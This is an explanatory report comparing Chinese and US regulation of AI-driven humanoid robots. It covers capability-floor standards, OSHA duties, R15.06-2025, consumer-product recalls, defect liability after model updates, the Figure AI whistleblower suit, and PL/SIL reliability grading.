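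Companies did much of the drafting, which began in 2025. According to 华's *首批人形机器人技术国标立项*, the state-backed Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics led the part on motion control, and the robot maker UBTECH led the part on manipulation. A UBTECH vice-president said at the time that there were no technical standards for accepting a delivered robot or for supervising products on the market.

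The fullest public explanation of the series is *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a 北京日报 interview with E Lei, who is responsible for standards at the Beijing centre. Its example is a robot that takes a cup of water from a table and hands it to a person sitting two metres away. The perception part covers how the robot locates the cup and the person. The decision-making and planning part covers how it decides what to do and which way to go, the motion control part covers the walk, and the manipulation part covers the grasp and the handover. A general part sets common terms and an overall architecture.

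The simulation standard provides what the newspaper calls a virtual exam hall. Every company's robot is tested in the same scenes under the same rules, so results from different companies can be compared even if they were obtained months apart.

These are the main figures in the newspaper's account:

| Subject | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on the robot's own joints and posture | At least 200 per second | Minimum |
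| Calculation of whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds per cycle | Requirement ("shall") |
| Control of individual joints | At most 1 millisecond per cycle | Recommendation ("should") |
| Top stable walking speed, flat ground, no load | At least 1 metre per second | Minimum |
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success | Minimum |
| Grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85% success | Minimum |
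| Moving heavy objects to a set place | 15 kilograms or more | Recommendation ("should") |
| Extracting and combining information | At least 95% accuracy | Minimum |
| Speed when close to people | At most 0.5 metres per second | Advised limit |

The last column matters because Chinese standards distinguish between 应 ("shall") and 宜 ("should"). A maker that claims to follow the standard must meet its "shall" clauses but may depart from its "should" clauses. The speed limit near people is only a recommendation in a voluntary document, so 北京日报 exaggerates when it also calls the figure a safety red line.

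E describes the figures as a floor and says they came from repeated talks with leading companies, start-ups and users. Some are low. According to E, a humanoid that updates its own state fewer than 200 times a second can hardly move, or moves awkwardly and can't do useful work. If so, that minimum mostly excludes robots that are too limited to be useful. The walking requirement is also modest compared with what the best machines can do. The Beijing centre's own Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre race in 2026 in 8.64 seconds, an average of more than 11 metres per second, though sprinting on a track is a very different task from walking steadily through a factory.

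### Which of these are safety requirements

Almost all of the figures measure whether the robot can work. Only the advised speed limit directly concerns the people around the robot, and the limit's effect on the example robot can be estimated.

If the example robot slows from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking force and response time, it must recognise an approaching person at about 1.5 metres instead of about 3.6. The energy of its forward movement falls to a ninth, because energy rises with the square of speed. A slower robot therefore gives its detector more time and does less damage if the detector fails.

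But the limit applies only near people, so a robot that fails to detect the crouching worker will keep walking at full speed. The newspaper also describes the figure as a walking pace, so it would not limit how fast an arm swings while the robot stands still, and it does little for someone the robot falls on.

Fast state updates and short control cycles help a robot keep its balance, which indirectly protects bystanders. International committees are drafting separate safety rules for balancing robots. The public accounts of the six standards give no figure for how often a robot may fail to detect a person, how hard it may hit one, or how reliably its stop function must work. Gasgoo says the perception part covers function and performance and is meant to make products easier to compare.

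A separate 2025 standard, for robot vision, is closer to the detector's task. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai-led standard fills global void in robot vision evaluation* (2025) describes 19 test indicators, grouped under human pose estimation, safety, and face, character and object recognition. The standard sorts robots into three levels of visual intelligence. A good result for human pose estimation would be relevant evidence about a person detector, but the maker would still have to show that the detector works with the robot's own cameras, at the distances and in the lighting of a real warehouse.

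### Learned models, retraining and updates

Neither the television summary of the six standards nor E's explanation mentions retraining, software updates or learning in use. The figures apply equally to a robot with a large VLA policy and to one whose engineers programmed every step. E presents this as deliberate, since the standards are supposed to guide the industry without restricting its choice of technical approach.

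An advantage of capability floors over the EU's approach is that an assessor can test whether a robot can pick up a box without first deciding whether its frozen model shows "self-evolving behaviour". The assessor can also measure success without interpreting the model's parameters.

The weakness is that a test result applies only to the version tested. If a maker changes the weights, the robot may do better at some tasks and worse at others, and there is no sign that the standards require a new test. A company that still advertises conformity after an update may be relying on results from a policy that none of its robots still run.

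The national AI subcommittee is drafting documents that deal more directly with learned models. SESEC's article on the standard system lists technical requirements for "embodied large model" systems, which had gone out for comment, and drafts on trustworthiness and evaluation. Their project numbers contain the letter Z, which marks a guiding technical document, so they will have even less force than a recommended standard. They may still influence contracts and later rules, especially if they define what counts as a new version of a model.

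### The first plans for mandatory standards

On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation, open from 3 to 9 December, on nine projects for mandatory national standards on humanoids. Three of them cover ethical design, electrical safety and mechanical safety, according to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). In August, Yin had said that several mandatory standards were still in research or preliminary research.

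The ministry is asking about proposed projects, not finished texts. The 29 mandatory projects that the Standardization Administration approved in June had schedules of 8 to 18 months. If it approves these projects with similar schedules, most of the humanoid standards would be ready in 2028, and makers would probably get a transition period after that.

The ethical design standard is aimed largely at homes, elder care and child care. Under the plan, a robot would have to keep reminding users that it is a robot and ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would be barred from encouraging emotional dependence and would need a single control that switches off its emotional mode. The planned data rules would matter more in a warehouse. They would require informed consent, deletion within set periods, encrypted storage of biometric data and irreversible destruction of a robot's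 data when it is scrapped.

These privacy rules could become China's first binding limits on how makers retrain humanoids. If the maker of the example robot wants to train the next version of its detector on camera recordings of workers, it might need the workers' consent and might have to delete the recordings before the next quarterly training run. Early deletion could also make accidents harder to reconstruct, unless the final text exempts safety records.

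It is too early to tell whether any of the other projects will deal with learned control. A mechanical safety standard could, for example, limit the force of a moving arm, which would constrain a learned policy without mentioning learning.

### Certification, subsidies and identity codes

Humanoids do not appear to need certification before sale in China. The compulsory scheme, known as CCC, applies to products in an official catalogue, and none of the 2026 announcements on humanoid standards adds them to it. In his August interview with 杨, Yin still described a safety-based mechanism for market access and a database of accidents as plans. Humanoids are covered by the general Product Quality Law, which requires products to be free of unreasonable danger to people.

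Makers can apply for a voluntary mark, CR (China Robot), which dates from 2016. Its testing includes electrical safety and electromagnetic compatibility (whether electronic devices interfere with each other). These tests are useful but show little about how a learned policy will move a robot near a worker.

Public money gives companies another reason to have their robots tested. Beijing pays awards of up to 500,000 yuan for the first practical use of a new robot, including humanoids. To qualify, the product must have a report from an accredited outside laboratory covering the performance figures in the city's catalogue, according to 北京市经济和信息化局's *机器人创新产品首试首用奖励申报说明*. Neither the maker nor the first user may own more than 20% of the other, which makes it harder to stage a sale between related companies. A maker that doesn't want the award can still sell the robot without the report.

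National test methods lag behind the performance floors. Drafting of a series of national standards for testing humanoid robots began only in August 2026, as reported in 证券时报's *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动*. A 90% success rate means little without details of which objects the robot had to grasp, where they lay and how many attempts it made. Unless the manipulation standard itself specifies these details, two laboratories could get different results for the same robot.

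China has moved faster on identifying individual robots. In June 2026 a management platform for humanoids, led by MIIT/TC08, opened in Beijing. It covers development, manufacturing, market approval, sales, maintenance, decommissioning and recycling, according to Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). Each robot gets a code of 29 characters:

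- Characters 1 and 2 identify the country.
- Characters 3 to 6 identify the company.
- Characters 7 to 12 identify the product model.
- Characters 13 to 29 are the serial number of the individual robot.

By August the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 humanoids, according to the newspaper page that carried 杨's interview. A draft specification would require a code for every humanoid, but SESEC lists it as a sector standard, so it could not bind makers by itself. The planned ethical design standard could bind makers, because it is to require a unique code that nobody can alter.

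The code has no field for the software version, so it identifies a robot's hardware but not which trained policy was controlling it. Two robots of the same model can run different weights, and one robot can run four versions in a year without any change to its code. The platform could store the version under maintenance, but the published description does not mention it.

### The case for early floors

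The strongest practical reason for setting floors now is that buyers cannot compare products. *China introduces a standard framework for humanoid and embodied intelligence* (Yang and Guo, 2026) reports that China had more than 140 humanoid makers and over 330 models at the start of 2026. E gives the example of parcel sorting, where companies count "items per hour" differently. Common definitions would let a warehouse operator write a meaningful performance clause into a contract.

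Common interfaces are another benefit. E compares them to standard screw holes in cars and says that if every robot has the same connections, a parts supplier does not have to study each maker's design. Peng Zhihui of AGIBOT argues that touch sensing especially needs standardization. He told 陈, in *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉*, that touch is important in nearly 80% of the industrial steps that people do well and conventional automation does badly, but touch-sensor technology is not standardized.

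Better manufacturing can also make robots safer. The founder of one robot maker told 王 and 张 (2026) that workers had applied glue unevenly when assembling motors, which made some robots move abnormally. The company had to add several layers of quality checks to solve the problem. Component standards could catch such faults before the robots reach customers, whereas testing the learned policy in simulation would not find them.

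Setting floors early risks choosing the wrong numbers. According to the public notes to the planning standard, no comparable foreign standard existed, so the drafters had little experience to draw on. Floors are less likely than detailed design requirements to hold back new technology, because a better robot passes them more easily. But once a figure appears in tenders and subsidy rules, companies may optimise for it and neglect abilities that nobody measures.

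### Why a success rate says little about harm

A simple formula shows how weak the connection between success and safety can be. The expected number of injuries per hour is

injuries per hour = n × [(1 − p) × h + p × g]

Here n is the number of grasps per hour, p is the success rate, h is the probability that a failed grasp injures someone, and g is the probability that a successful grasp does. The manipulation standard sets a floor for p but, as far as the published figures show, no limit on h or g.

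A robot that succeeds at its task more often can also injure people more often. Two hypothetical robots each attempt 100 grasps an hour and injure people only when a grasp fails. The first succeeds 90% of the time, and one in a million of its failures causes an injury, because it usually just drops the box at its feet. The second succeeds 99% of the time, but one in 10,000 of its failures causes an injury, because it sometimes throws its arm out to recover the box. The first robot causes an average of one injury per 100,000 hours, and the second causes one per 10,000 hours, which is ten times the rate.

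A robot can also cause harm while completing its task. If it knocks a person over and then puts the box on the right shelf, a test that counts only delivered boxes records a success.

Supporters of capability floors can reply that competence does protect people in some jobs. The template for a 2026 deployment programme, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, gives the example of a battery factory where workers plug in test cables carrying several hundred volts and risk electric arcs. A robot that can do this job dependably would keep them out of danger. The template's target is a 99% success rate, far above the national floor for grasping, with at most 15 seconds per operation. At 240 operations an hour, a 90% success rate would mean 24 failures an hour, and someone would have to repeatedly approach the high-voltage equipment to deal with them.

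The capability floors are worth having, mainly because they give buyers and engineers a common measure. Meeting them does not justify letting a robot work beside people. To justify that, a maker needs evidence about failures that cause harm, and the planned mandatory standards will have to require this evidence if they are to provide what the floors lack.

### The example robot in a Chinese warehouse

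Suppose the maker sells the example robot to a warehouse in China in May 2027. To claim that the robot meets the new standards, the maker would have to show, among other things, that it can grasp rigid boxes with one arm at least 90% of the time. The standards also recommend, but do not require, that the robot be able to move 15 kilograms.

A robot whose VLA policy takes longer than 20 milliseconds to compute its actions, as π₀ does, could still comply with the rule on motion control. The rule covers the calculation of whole-body movement, which a separate controller may handle.

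China regulates the learned person detector much less closely than the EU does. No known clause requires an outside body to examine it or limits how often it may miss a person. Replacing it with a conventional laser scanner leaves the Chinese procedure unchanged, whereas in the EU this change can remove the need for a notified body. The six standards also contain no published reliability figure that the conventional stop controller must meet.

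When the maker releases new weights in August, it can keep its claim of conformity without any known duty to repeat the tests. The warehouse operator can demand more by contract, for instance that every new version must pass the simulation tests before it reaches the robots. This would be quick and cost little, and it would catch some updates that made the robot worse, but not all, because a policy can do well in a fixed set of scenes and fail in slightly different ones, as π₀ and OpenVLA did.

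If the robot then injures a worker in September, investigators can use its identity code to identify the maker, the model and the individual machine. To find out whether the August weights caused the injury, they will need the maker's records of which version was running. The six standards are not known to require the maker to keep such records.

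## The United States: employer duties, voluntary standards and liability

US law has no counterpart to the CE marking for robots, because Congress placed the main safety duties on employers in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, can fine a warehouse operator for using a dangerous robot, but it cannot order the manufacturer to redesign or recall it. A manufacturer may declare that its robot follows a voluntary standard, and customers can enforce that declaration by contract, but no market surveillance authority checks it.

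The EU's dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" does not arise in US law, because none of these duties depends on how a robot acquired its behaviour. The difficult questions are whether the employer knew or should have known of a hazard, and whether an injured worker can show that a set of trained weights was defective.

### OSHA's general rules

OSHA has no standards specific to robotics (OSHA, *Robotics*), so employers have to apply its general rules. States may run their own programmes, which must be at least as effective as the federal one and can be stricter.

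The general rule on hazardous energy requires workers to cut off and lock a machine's energy sources, and make any stored energy safe, before they service it. A standing humanoid stores energy, so someone has to seat it or hang it from a frame before a technician reaches into it.

This rule was central to a case against Ajin USA, a car-parts maker in Alabama. In 2016 a 20-year-old worker entered a robot station with colleagues to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA proposed penalties of about $2.57 million against Ajin and two staffing agencies. The total was so high because OSHA counted many violations separately. Ajin later pleaded guilty to a federal charge, and in 2020 a court ordered it to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million in restitution. In 2025 the maximum OSHA penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one.

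The machine-guarding rule requires employers to protect workers from hazards such as pinch points, rotating parts, flying chips and the place where a machine works on its material. A fence around a robot arm is a common way to comply. The rule applies less clearly to a humanoid that walks among people and unexpectedly swings a box at someone. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled for Loren Cook Company after a lathe threw a 12-pound workpiece that killed the operator. The court held that the rule covers the routine operation of machines, not catastrophic failures. The decision is binding in only one federal circuit.

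A warehouse operator could argue that a sudden swing by a robot running a VLA policy is a failure of the same kind. OSHA could reply that the robot's arms sweep through the same space all day, so a blow from one is a hazard of ordinary operation. OSHA has the better argument, because a learned policy has no programmed path to distinguish a routine movement from an abnormal one.

### What OSHA must prove under the General Duty Clause

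Where no OSHA standard applies to a hazard, the General Duty Clause fills the gap. Congress meant it as a catch-all, since OSHA could not write standards for every kind of workplace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*. To establish a violation, OSHA has to prove four elements, which the National Law Review sets out:

- The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard, and employees were exposed to it.
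- The hazard was recognized.
- It was causing, or likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
- A feasible and useful method of correcting it existed.

For the example robot, three of these are fairly easy to prove. Workers walk within reach of the robot, a heavy box can fracture a skull, and the operator could have fitted a laser scanner or kept people out of the aisle. The argument would be about whether the hazard was recognized.

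A hazard counts as recognized if either the employer or its industry recognizes it, as Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause* explains. But according to OSHA's manual for inspectors, another industry's knowledge of the hazard is generally not enough. The relevant industry here is probably warehousing. Robotics researchers know that a VLA policy can fail when a camera moves slightly, but this does not by itself prove that warehouse operators know it.

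Much depends on how broadly OSHA describes the hazard. OSHA will prefer a broad description, such as moving machines hitting people, which every warehouse operator knows can happen. The employer will prefer to define the hazard as a particular neural network failing to detect a crouching worker in poor light, because far fewer operators know how often that happens.

OSHA can also rely on what the employer itself knew. Evidence of this may include company memos, safety rules, near-miss reports and corrective measures that the employer did not keep up, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause*. Learned robots can produce a lot of this evidence. If the maker of the example robot sends the warehouse operator a monthly list of times the robot braked late, the operator will find it hard to deny knowing about the late braking. This gives a careless operator a reason not to request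 the list, though it could still be liable for a hazard that its industry recognizes.

The clause protects only the cited employer's own staff. Suppose the maker sends out new weights in April, and the robot detects people less reliably with them than with the January version. OSHA cannot cite the maker under the clause for the danger to the warehouse's workers, even though the maker caused it and the warehouse may have had no way to discover it. OSHA could cite the maker only if the maker's own employees, such as technicians on site, were exposed.

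### How a voluntary standard becomes evidence

OSHA cannot enforce an industry standard as such, but it can use one to show that an industry recognizes a hazard. According to OSHA guidance quoted by Abrams (2016), a standard may also be evidence of a feasible way to correct the hazard. A standard can therefore help prove two of the four elements. Abrams also warns that a company that helps write a standard, even through its trade association, may be presumed to know what it contains.

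The practice is old in robotics. In an instruction to its staff, OSHA (1987) let them use the 1986 edition of R15.06, the national standard for industrial robots. OSHA's technical manual now has a chapter that helps inspectors evaluate robots and ways to correct hazards. OSHA based the chapter partly on consensus standards, and the table of contents includes industrial mobile robots.

A standard becomes binding if OSHA writes it into a regulation, and then only its mandatory provisions apply. OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* gives the example of a 1969 standard for vehicle-mounted work platforms. The disadvantage of adopting a standard this way is that the regulation remains tied to one edition until OSHA amends it. R15.06 is not part of any OSHA regulation, so the industry can revise it without waiting for the government, though OSHA's robotics page still lists the outdated 2012 edition.

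### R15.06-2025 and its three parts

The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group, publishes R15.06. The complete 2025 edition has 403 pages and appeared on 29 October 2025. The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026) describes how it is divided:

- **Part 1** is for robot makers and adopts ISO 10218-1:2025.
- **Part 2** is mainly for integrators, the companies that install a robot and fit it to a job. It adopts ISO 10218-2:2025.
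- **Part 3** is for users, normally employers. US and Canadian experts wrote it, and it has no ISO counterpart.

Part 3 exists because ISO standards are not allowed to set requirements for users, according to Workplace Material Handling & Safety's *The Latest in Robot Safety Standards*. Part 3 suits a legal system in which the employer has the main duty, but a company's duties under the standard depend on what it does. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out that many users buy equipment and assemble it themselves without realising that Part 2 then applies to them. A warehouse that decides where the example robot works and what it carries may therefore be doing an integrator's job.

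Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 ISO texts clause by clause and give these limits:

| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the moving arm | At most 10 kilograms | Any robot that exceeds one of the Class I limits |
| Force | At most 50 newtons | |
| Speed | At most 0.25 metres per second | |
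| Reliability of safety functions | PL b | PL d |

The 2011 edition required PL d for every robot, so the new classes make light, slow robots cheaper to build. The example robot walks at 1.5 metres per second, six times the Class I speed limit. If Part 1 applied to the whole machine, the robot's safety functions would generally have to reach PL d. Engineers do not yet know how to calculate that grade for a learned detector.

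The new edition also specifies much more precisely which safety functions a robot needs. It contains more than 30, compared with two or three in the 2012 edition, according to Maren Roush, A3's standards manager for robotics (Mehta, 2025, *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*). They include monitoring the robot's speed and limiting its stopping distance. An annex to Part 2 sets a minimum reliability for specific functions.

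These figures make the change look larger than it was. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots said in A3's *ISO10218 Update Roberta Nelson Shea full interview* that much of the revision writes down what engineers already did. Her example is the new requirement that a robot be mechanically strong enough, which every maker already met because the robot wouldn't work otherwise.

One addition in the 2025 edition that she considers important is a requirement for safety functions for extra machinery that a robot controls, such as a track that carries it along a production line. Many users had assumed that a speed limit set in the robot also applied to the track, but it did so only if someone had specifically implemented it.

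For robots that work near people, Part 2 incorporates limits on contact force and pressure for 29 body regions, although the annex containing them is informative, not binding. It does make the formula for a safe distance between robot and worker mandatory. Both apply to the physical result of a movement, whatever software produced it, so an inspector could measure how hard the example robot's arm presses against a test device without knowing how the VLA policy works. But the measurement would cover only the movements the robot made during the test.

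### What the standard leaves out about AI

The new subjects in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) and *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) are cybersecurity, robot classes, contact with people and clearer functional safety. Neither standard's list of main changes mentions AI or machine learning, nor do the headings of Part 1.

Roush argues that the standard can still be used for AI-driven robots because it requires a risk assessment. She is right that this duty has no exception for learned behaviour. If a policy might throw a box, assessors have to consider it. But the standard gives little guidance on how to do the assessment. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition of Part 1 listed matters that the assessment had to cover, while the 2025 edition only requires makers to follow ISO 12100:2010. That general method predates robot foundation models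 and does not explain how to estimate how often a neural network will fail to detect a person.

Some of the software rules could be useful for learned systems. Part 1 adds requirements for the settings of safety functions, including checks such as checksums, short codes that change if someone alters the data. A maker could use a checksum to confirm that a robot is running the approved weights. This would reveal a corrupted or mistaken update, but not whether the approved weights were safe.

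The standard's scope is a more immediate problem for humanoids. The new definition of an industrial robot includes an arm mounted on a mobile platform, but Part 2 does not cover hazards from the platform's movement. A separate US standard, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots, and international committees are still drafting rules for robots that have to balance. R15.06 may therefore cover the example robot's arms, but it does not cover the danger that the robot walks into somebody or falls on them. R15.06 also assumes that only working adults are present, which holds in warehouses but not in homes, and it expressly excludes consumer products.

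Because of these gaps, OSHA also cannot use R15.06 in a General Duty Clause case to show that the industry recognized the hazard of a robot falling on a worker. It would need other evidence, which could include the maker's instructions or warnings about stability.

### Private testing and who can demand it

The nearest US counterpart to a notified body is a nationally recognized testing laboratory, or NRTL. OSHA recognizes these private organisations, which include UL and Intertek, to certify products against specified standards. Their role in robotics comes mainly from OSHA's electrical safety rules, which require employers to use approved equipment. This normally means equipment that an NRTL has certified. For custom-made equipment, an employer can instead keep the maker's test data and show them to OSHA on request.

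UL's standard for industrial robots and robotic equipment is UL 1740, which is on OSHA's list of consensus standards. UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, such as those in homes and shops. Certification applies to a product line, and the laboratory visits the factory periodically to check that production still matches what it tested.

Field evaluation is an alternative for a machine that arrives without a certification mark. An engineer examines the individual machine on site, usually for electrical and fire hazards, and attaches a label if it passes. This is useful for a single custom robot but would be slow and expensive for a fleet of 300 humanoids. It is also not designed to predict how a VLA policy will behave after the inspection.

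Several parties can demand these tests, for different reasons:

| Who | When | What they can demand |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA | During an inspection | Proof that electrical equipment is approved |
| Local electrical inspector | Before accepting an installation | Certification, or a field evaluation if there is none |
| Employer | In the purchase contract | Whatever the maker agrees to, such as R15.06 conformity or a UL certificate |
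| Insurer | Before agreeing to cover the site | Any test it makes a condition of the policy |

The inspector's role is limited because electrical codes deal with wiring and the equipment connected to it. For a battery-powered humanoid, an inspector may look mainly at the charging station.

Employers and insurers have more freedom to set their own conditions. A warehouse operator could refuse new weights until the maker has tested them on recordings from that warehouse, including footage of crouching workers and dark aisles. An insurer could charge less for a robot with a conventional scanner. These conditions could come close to what an EU notified body does, but they depend on how much the buyer knows and how badly the maker wants the contract. A small warehouse renting two robots will probably have to accept the maker's standard terms.

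### Robots in the home

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) protects families that have a humanoid robot at home, which OSHA and R15.06 do not. It acts mainly after sale and does not approve robots in advance. It can write mandatory standards for consumer products, but manufacturers normally follow voluntary standards where no mandatory one exists.

The CPSC's most important power comes from a reporting duty. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the information is unclear, the company may first investigate, normally for up to ten working days. The Commission can then negotiate a recall, which is the usual course, or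 seek to order one after a hearing.

The duty is easy to apply to a mechanical defect. If a batch of batteries catches fire, the company knows which units to recall. With a learned policy, it is harder to say when the 24 hours begin. A company that trains its robots on recordings from thousands of homes will see failed tasks every day and must decide which of them indicate a defect.

This will soon be a practical problem. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that the US company Figure AI tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes where it had not been trained. The robot completed 237 of 420 household trials, or about 56%. Most of the 183 failures may have been harmless. To meet its reporting duty, a company would need to sort failures by how dangerous they are, distinguishing, for example, a robot that stops in front of a dishwasher from one that drops a pan beside a child.

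Recalls may be easier for connected robots, since the maker can disable a dangerous function or send new weights overnight. The CPSC would still have to judge whether the new weights removed the hazard. Figure's founder expects to lease home robots rather than sell them. Consumer safety law would still apply to leased robots, but leasing could help the company find and retrieve them.

### Suing the maker

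A warehouse worker injured by a robot in the United States usually cannot sue the employer. Workers' compensation, insurance that pays for injuries at work whoever was at fault, normally replaces that right. The worker can still sue the robot's manufacturer. The rules vary by state, but courts generally recognize three kinds of product defect.

A unit has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its design, for example because its brake was assembled wrongly. A learned policy will rarely fit this category, because every robot in the fleet has the same weights, which the maker intended to install.

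A design defect affects the whole product line. Many courts ask whether the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design. In simplified form, leaving out a safety feature is unreasonable if

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here B is the cost of the feature per robot, including any loss of usefulness. The probability of a serious injury over the robot's life is p₀ without the feature and p₁ with it, and L is the harm measured in money. Juries do not have to do this calculation, but the formula shows which facts the two sides will argue about.

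Suppose a conventional scanner would cost $8,000 per robot and an injury would cause $10 million in harm. If the scanner reduced the probability of injury from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000, its expected benefit would be $15,000, and the maker should have fitted it. If the probability without the scanner were only 1 in 1,000, the benefit would be $5,000, and the maker could justify leaving it out. The result depends on how often the learned detector misses people, and there may be no reliable figure for that.

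The worker would find it even harder to show that the model's weights were defective. An expert cannot trace an arm's swing to one parameter among several billion, as they might trace it to a missing bolt. The worker would also have to propose an alternative, such as a model trained on more images of crouching people, and show that it would have prevented the accident. A missing scanner or an excessive speed is much easier to prove, so lawyers will probably focus on the conventional safeguards around the model.

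Quarterly retraining also creates a problem with evidence. Suppose the robot injures a worker in March, and the April weights detect crouching workers much better. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the worker cannot use a safety improvement made after the injury to prove that the product was defective. A court may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was possible if the maker denies it. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging companies from fixing their products. It does not exclude the better weights if they were already available in February but the maker had not yet sent them to this warehouse.

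Some courts let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, if such accidents do not normally happen without one and the evidence rules out other causes. This could help a worker who was standing in full view when the robot struck. It would help less with a worker half hidden behind a pallet, whom even a well-designed detector might have missed. In either case the worker's lawyers will need the camera images, the instructions and the exact version of the weights, all of which the maker probably holds.

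The remaining type of defect is a failure to warn. If the maker knows that its detector works poorly in dim light, it has to tell the warehouse. A warning does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer. EU machinery law similarly puts design before warnings. In many states, the maker must also warn users after sale if it learns of a serious risk and can identify and reach them. A company that receives data from its robots every day will find it hard to argue that it could not identify or reach their users.

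Following R15.06 helps a manufacturer in court, but in most states a jury may treat compliance as evidence of reasonable design and still decide that the industry's standard was too low. The standard does not address AI, which makes this outcome more likely because a worker can argue that the committee never considered the hazard.

### The complaint against Figure AI

A lawsuit against Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, gives a rare account of safety decisions inside such a company, though only from the plaintiff's side. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

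Gruendel alleges that he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also describes a malfunction in which a robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door (VnExpress, *Engineer says he was fired after warning*). According to the complaint, he had presented a safety plan to two prospective investors, and Figure "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed. Kalil's longer account, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, lists further allegations, including that the company dropped a project to certify the emergency stop and that employees stood near robots without the required barriers.

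Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. As of early December 2026, no trial had tested the allegations.

The case concerns Gruendel's dismissal rather than an injury, so a court could decide it without ruling on whether the robots were defective or safe. It still matters for safety because, in the United States, an employee's complaint may be the first information about a robot's safety that anyone outside the company receives. In Europe, a notified body would have examined at least some of the same safety systems before sale if the robots had needed its approval. If one of these robots later injured someone, a lawyer could also try to use internal warnings like his to show what the company knew.

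### Does the system have to wait for injuries?

Supporters of the US approach can point out that it lets companies use new protective technology as soon as it works. A warehouse can install the example robot in January 2027 without waiting for an authority to interpret "self-evolving behaviour" or for an available notified body. If the maker finds a weakness in the robot's detector, it can send out better weights the same day. The General Duty Clause applies to the robot from its first shift, without any amendment to the law.

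Roush adds that industrial robots have a much better safety record than other machinery, and she credits the standards. She works for the organisation that publishes them, but her argument is reasonable. It applies less to humanoids, because the record comes mostly from robots that repeat programmed movements, often behind fences.

Voluntary standards are also slower than this argument suggests. The revision of R15.06 took seven years, while researchers have retrained a policy shared by a fleet of robots in a few hours of operation. Nelson Shea expects companies to adopt the new edition gradually and says compliance often becomes urgent "only when a deadline is real". US law sets no deadline for R15.06. In the United States, therefore, robots, and sometimes the contracts under which warehouses use them, adapt faster than the rules.

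Critics object that the system relies on injuries to reveal hazards. Workers cannot sue a maker before they are injured, and a new hazard may become widely recognized only after it has hurt people. The criticism is partly unfair, because OSHA can act on near-miss reports and the prospect of a large verdict encourages makers to prevent accidents. That incentive is weaker for a company that expects to be bought, or to run out of money, before the first verdict.

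The objection is most serious for updates, since faulty weights affect every warehouse that installs them. An employer must report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital within 24. But employers have no general duty to report near misses, and OSHA's injury form asks for the object that harmed the worker but not the software version. OSHA also has no general duty to alert the other warehouses. They depend on the maker to warn them, and the maker may first have to work out whether its new weights caused the accident.

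## How to show that a learned safety function is reliable enough

A European notified body and an American jury may both need to know how often the example robot's learned camera system fails to detect a person. For safety functions that use relays and laser scanners, engineers have an established grading system based on how rarely the function fails dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people unprotected. Standards bodies are still working out whether and how such grades can apply to neural networks.

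### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Machine builders rate the reliability of safety functions on two scales: the performance level (PL), from ISO 13849-1, and the safety integrity level (SIL), from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 62061 applies SILs to machinery, and its latest amendment was published in March 2026 (IEC, *Safety of machinery*, 2026). According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 robot standards follow the current editions of ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061.

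| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | None |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

The example robot's safety functions would generally need PL d, so each must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. The control system must also meet ISO 13849-1's rules on its structure, on how well it detects its own faults and on avoiding design errors.

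*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) bases the required grade of reliability on how severe the injury could be, how long people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid the harm. In the paper's account, assessors first review design documents or source code, then experiment on the machine. Assessors can't read a neural network's weights as they would source code, so the experiments have to supply more of the evidence.

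### Hardware faults, design errors and misjudgements

A random hardware fault happens when a part breaks down at an unpredictable moment, such as when a relay contact welds shut. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of such parts.

A design error is present in every unit. If a programmer enters a stopping distance in metres where the software expects feet, every robot will brake too late in the same situation. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure and control it mainly through the development process, for example by writing detailed specifications and tracing each test back to a requirement.

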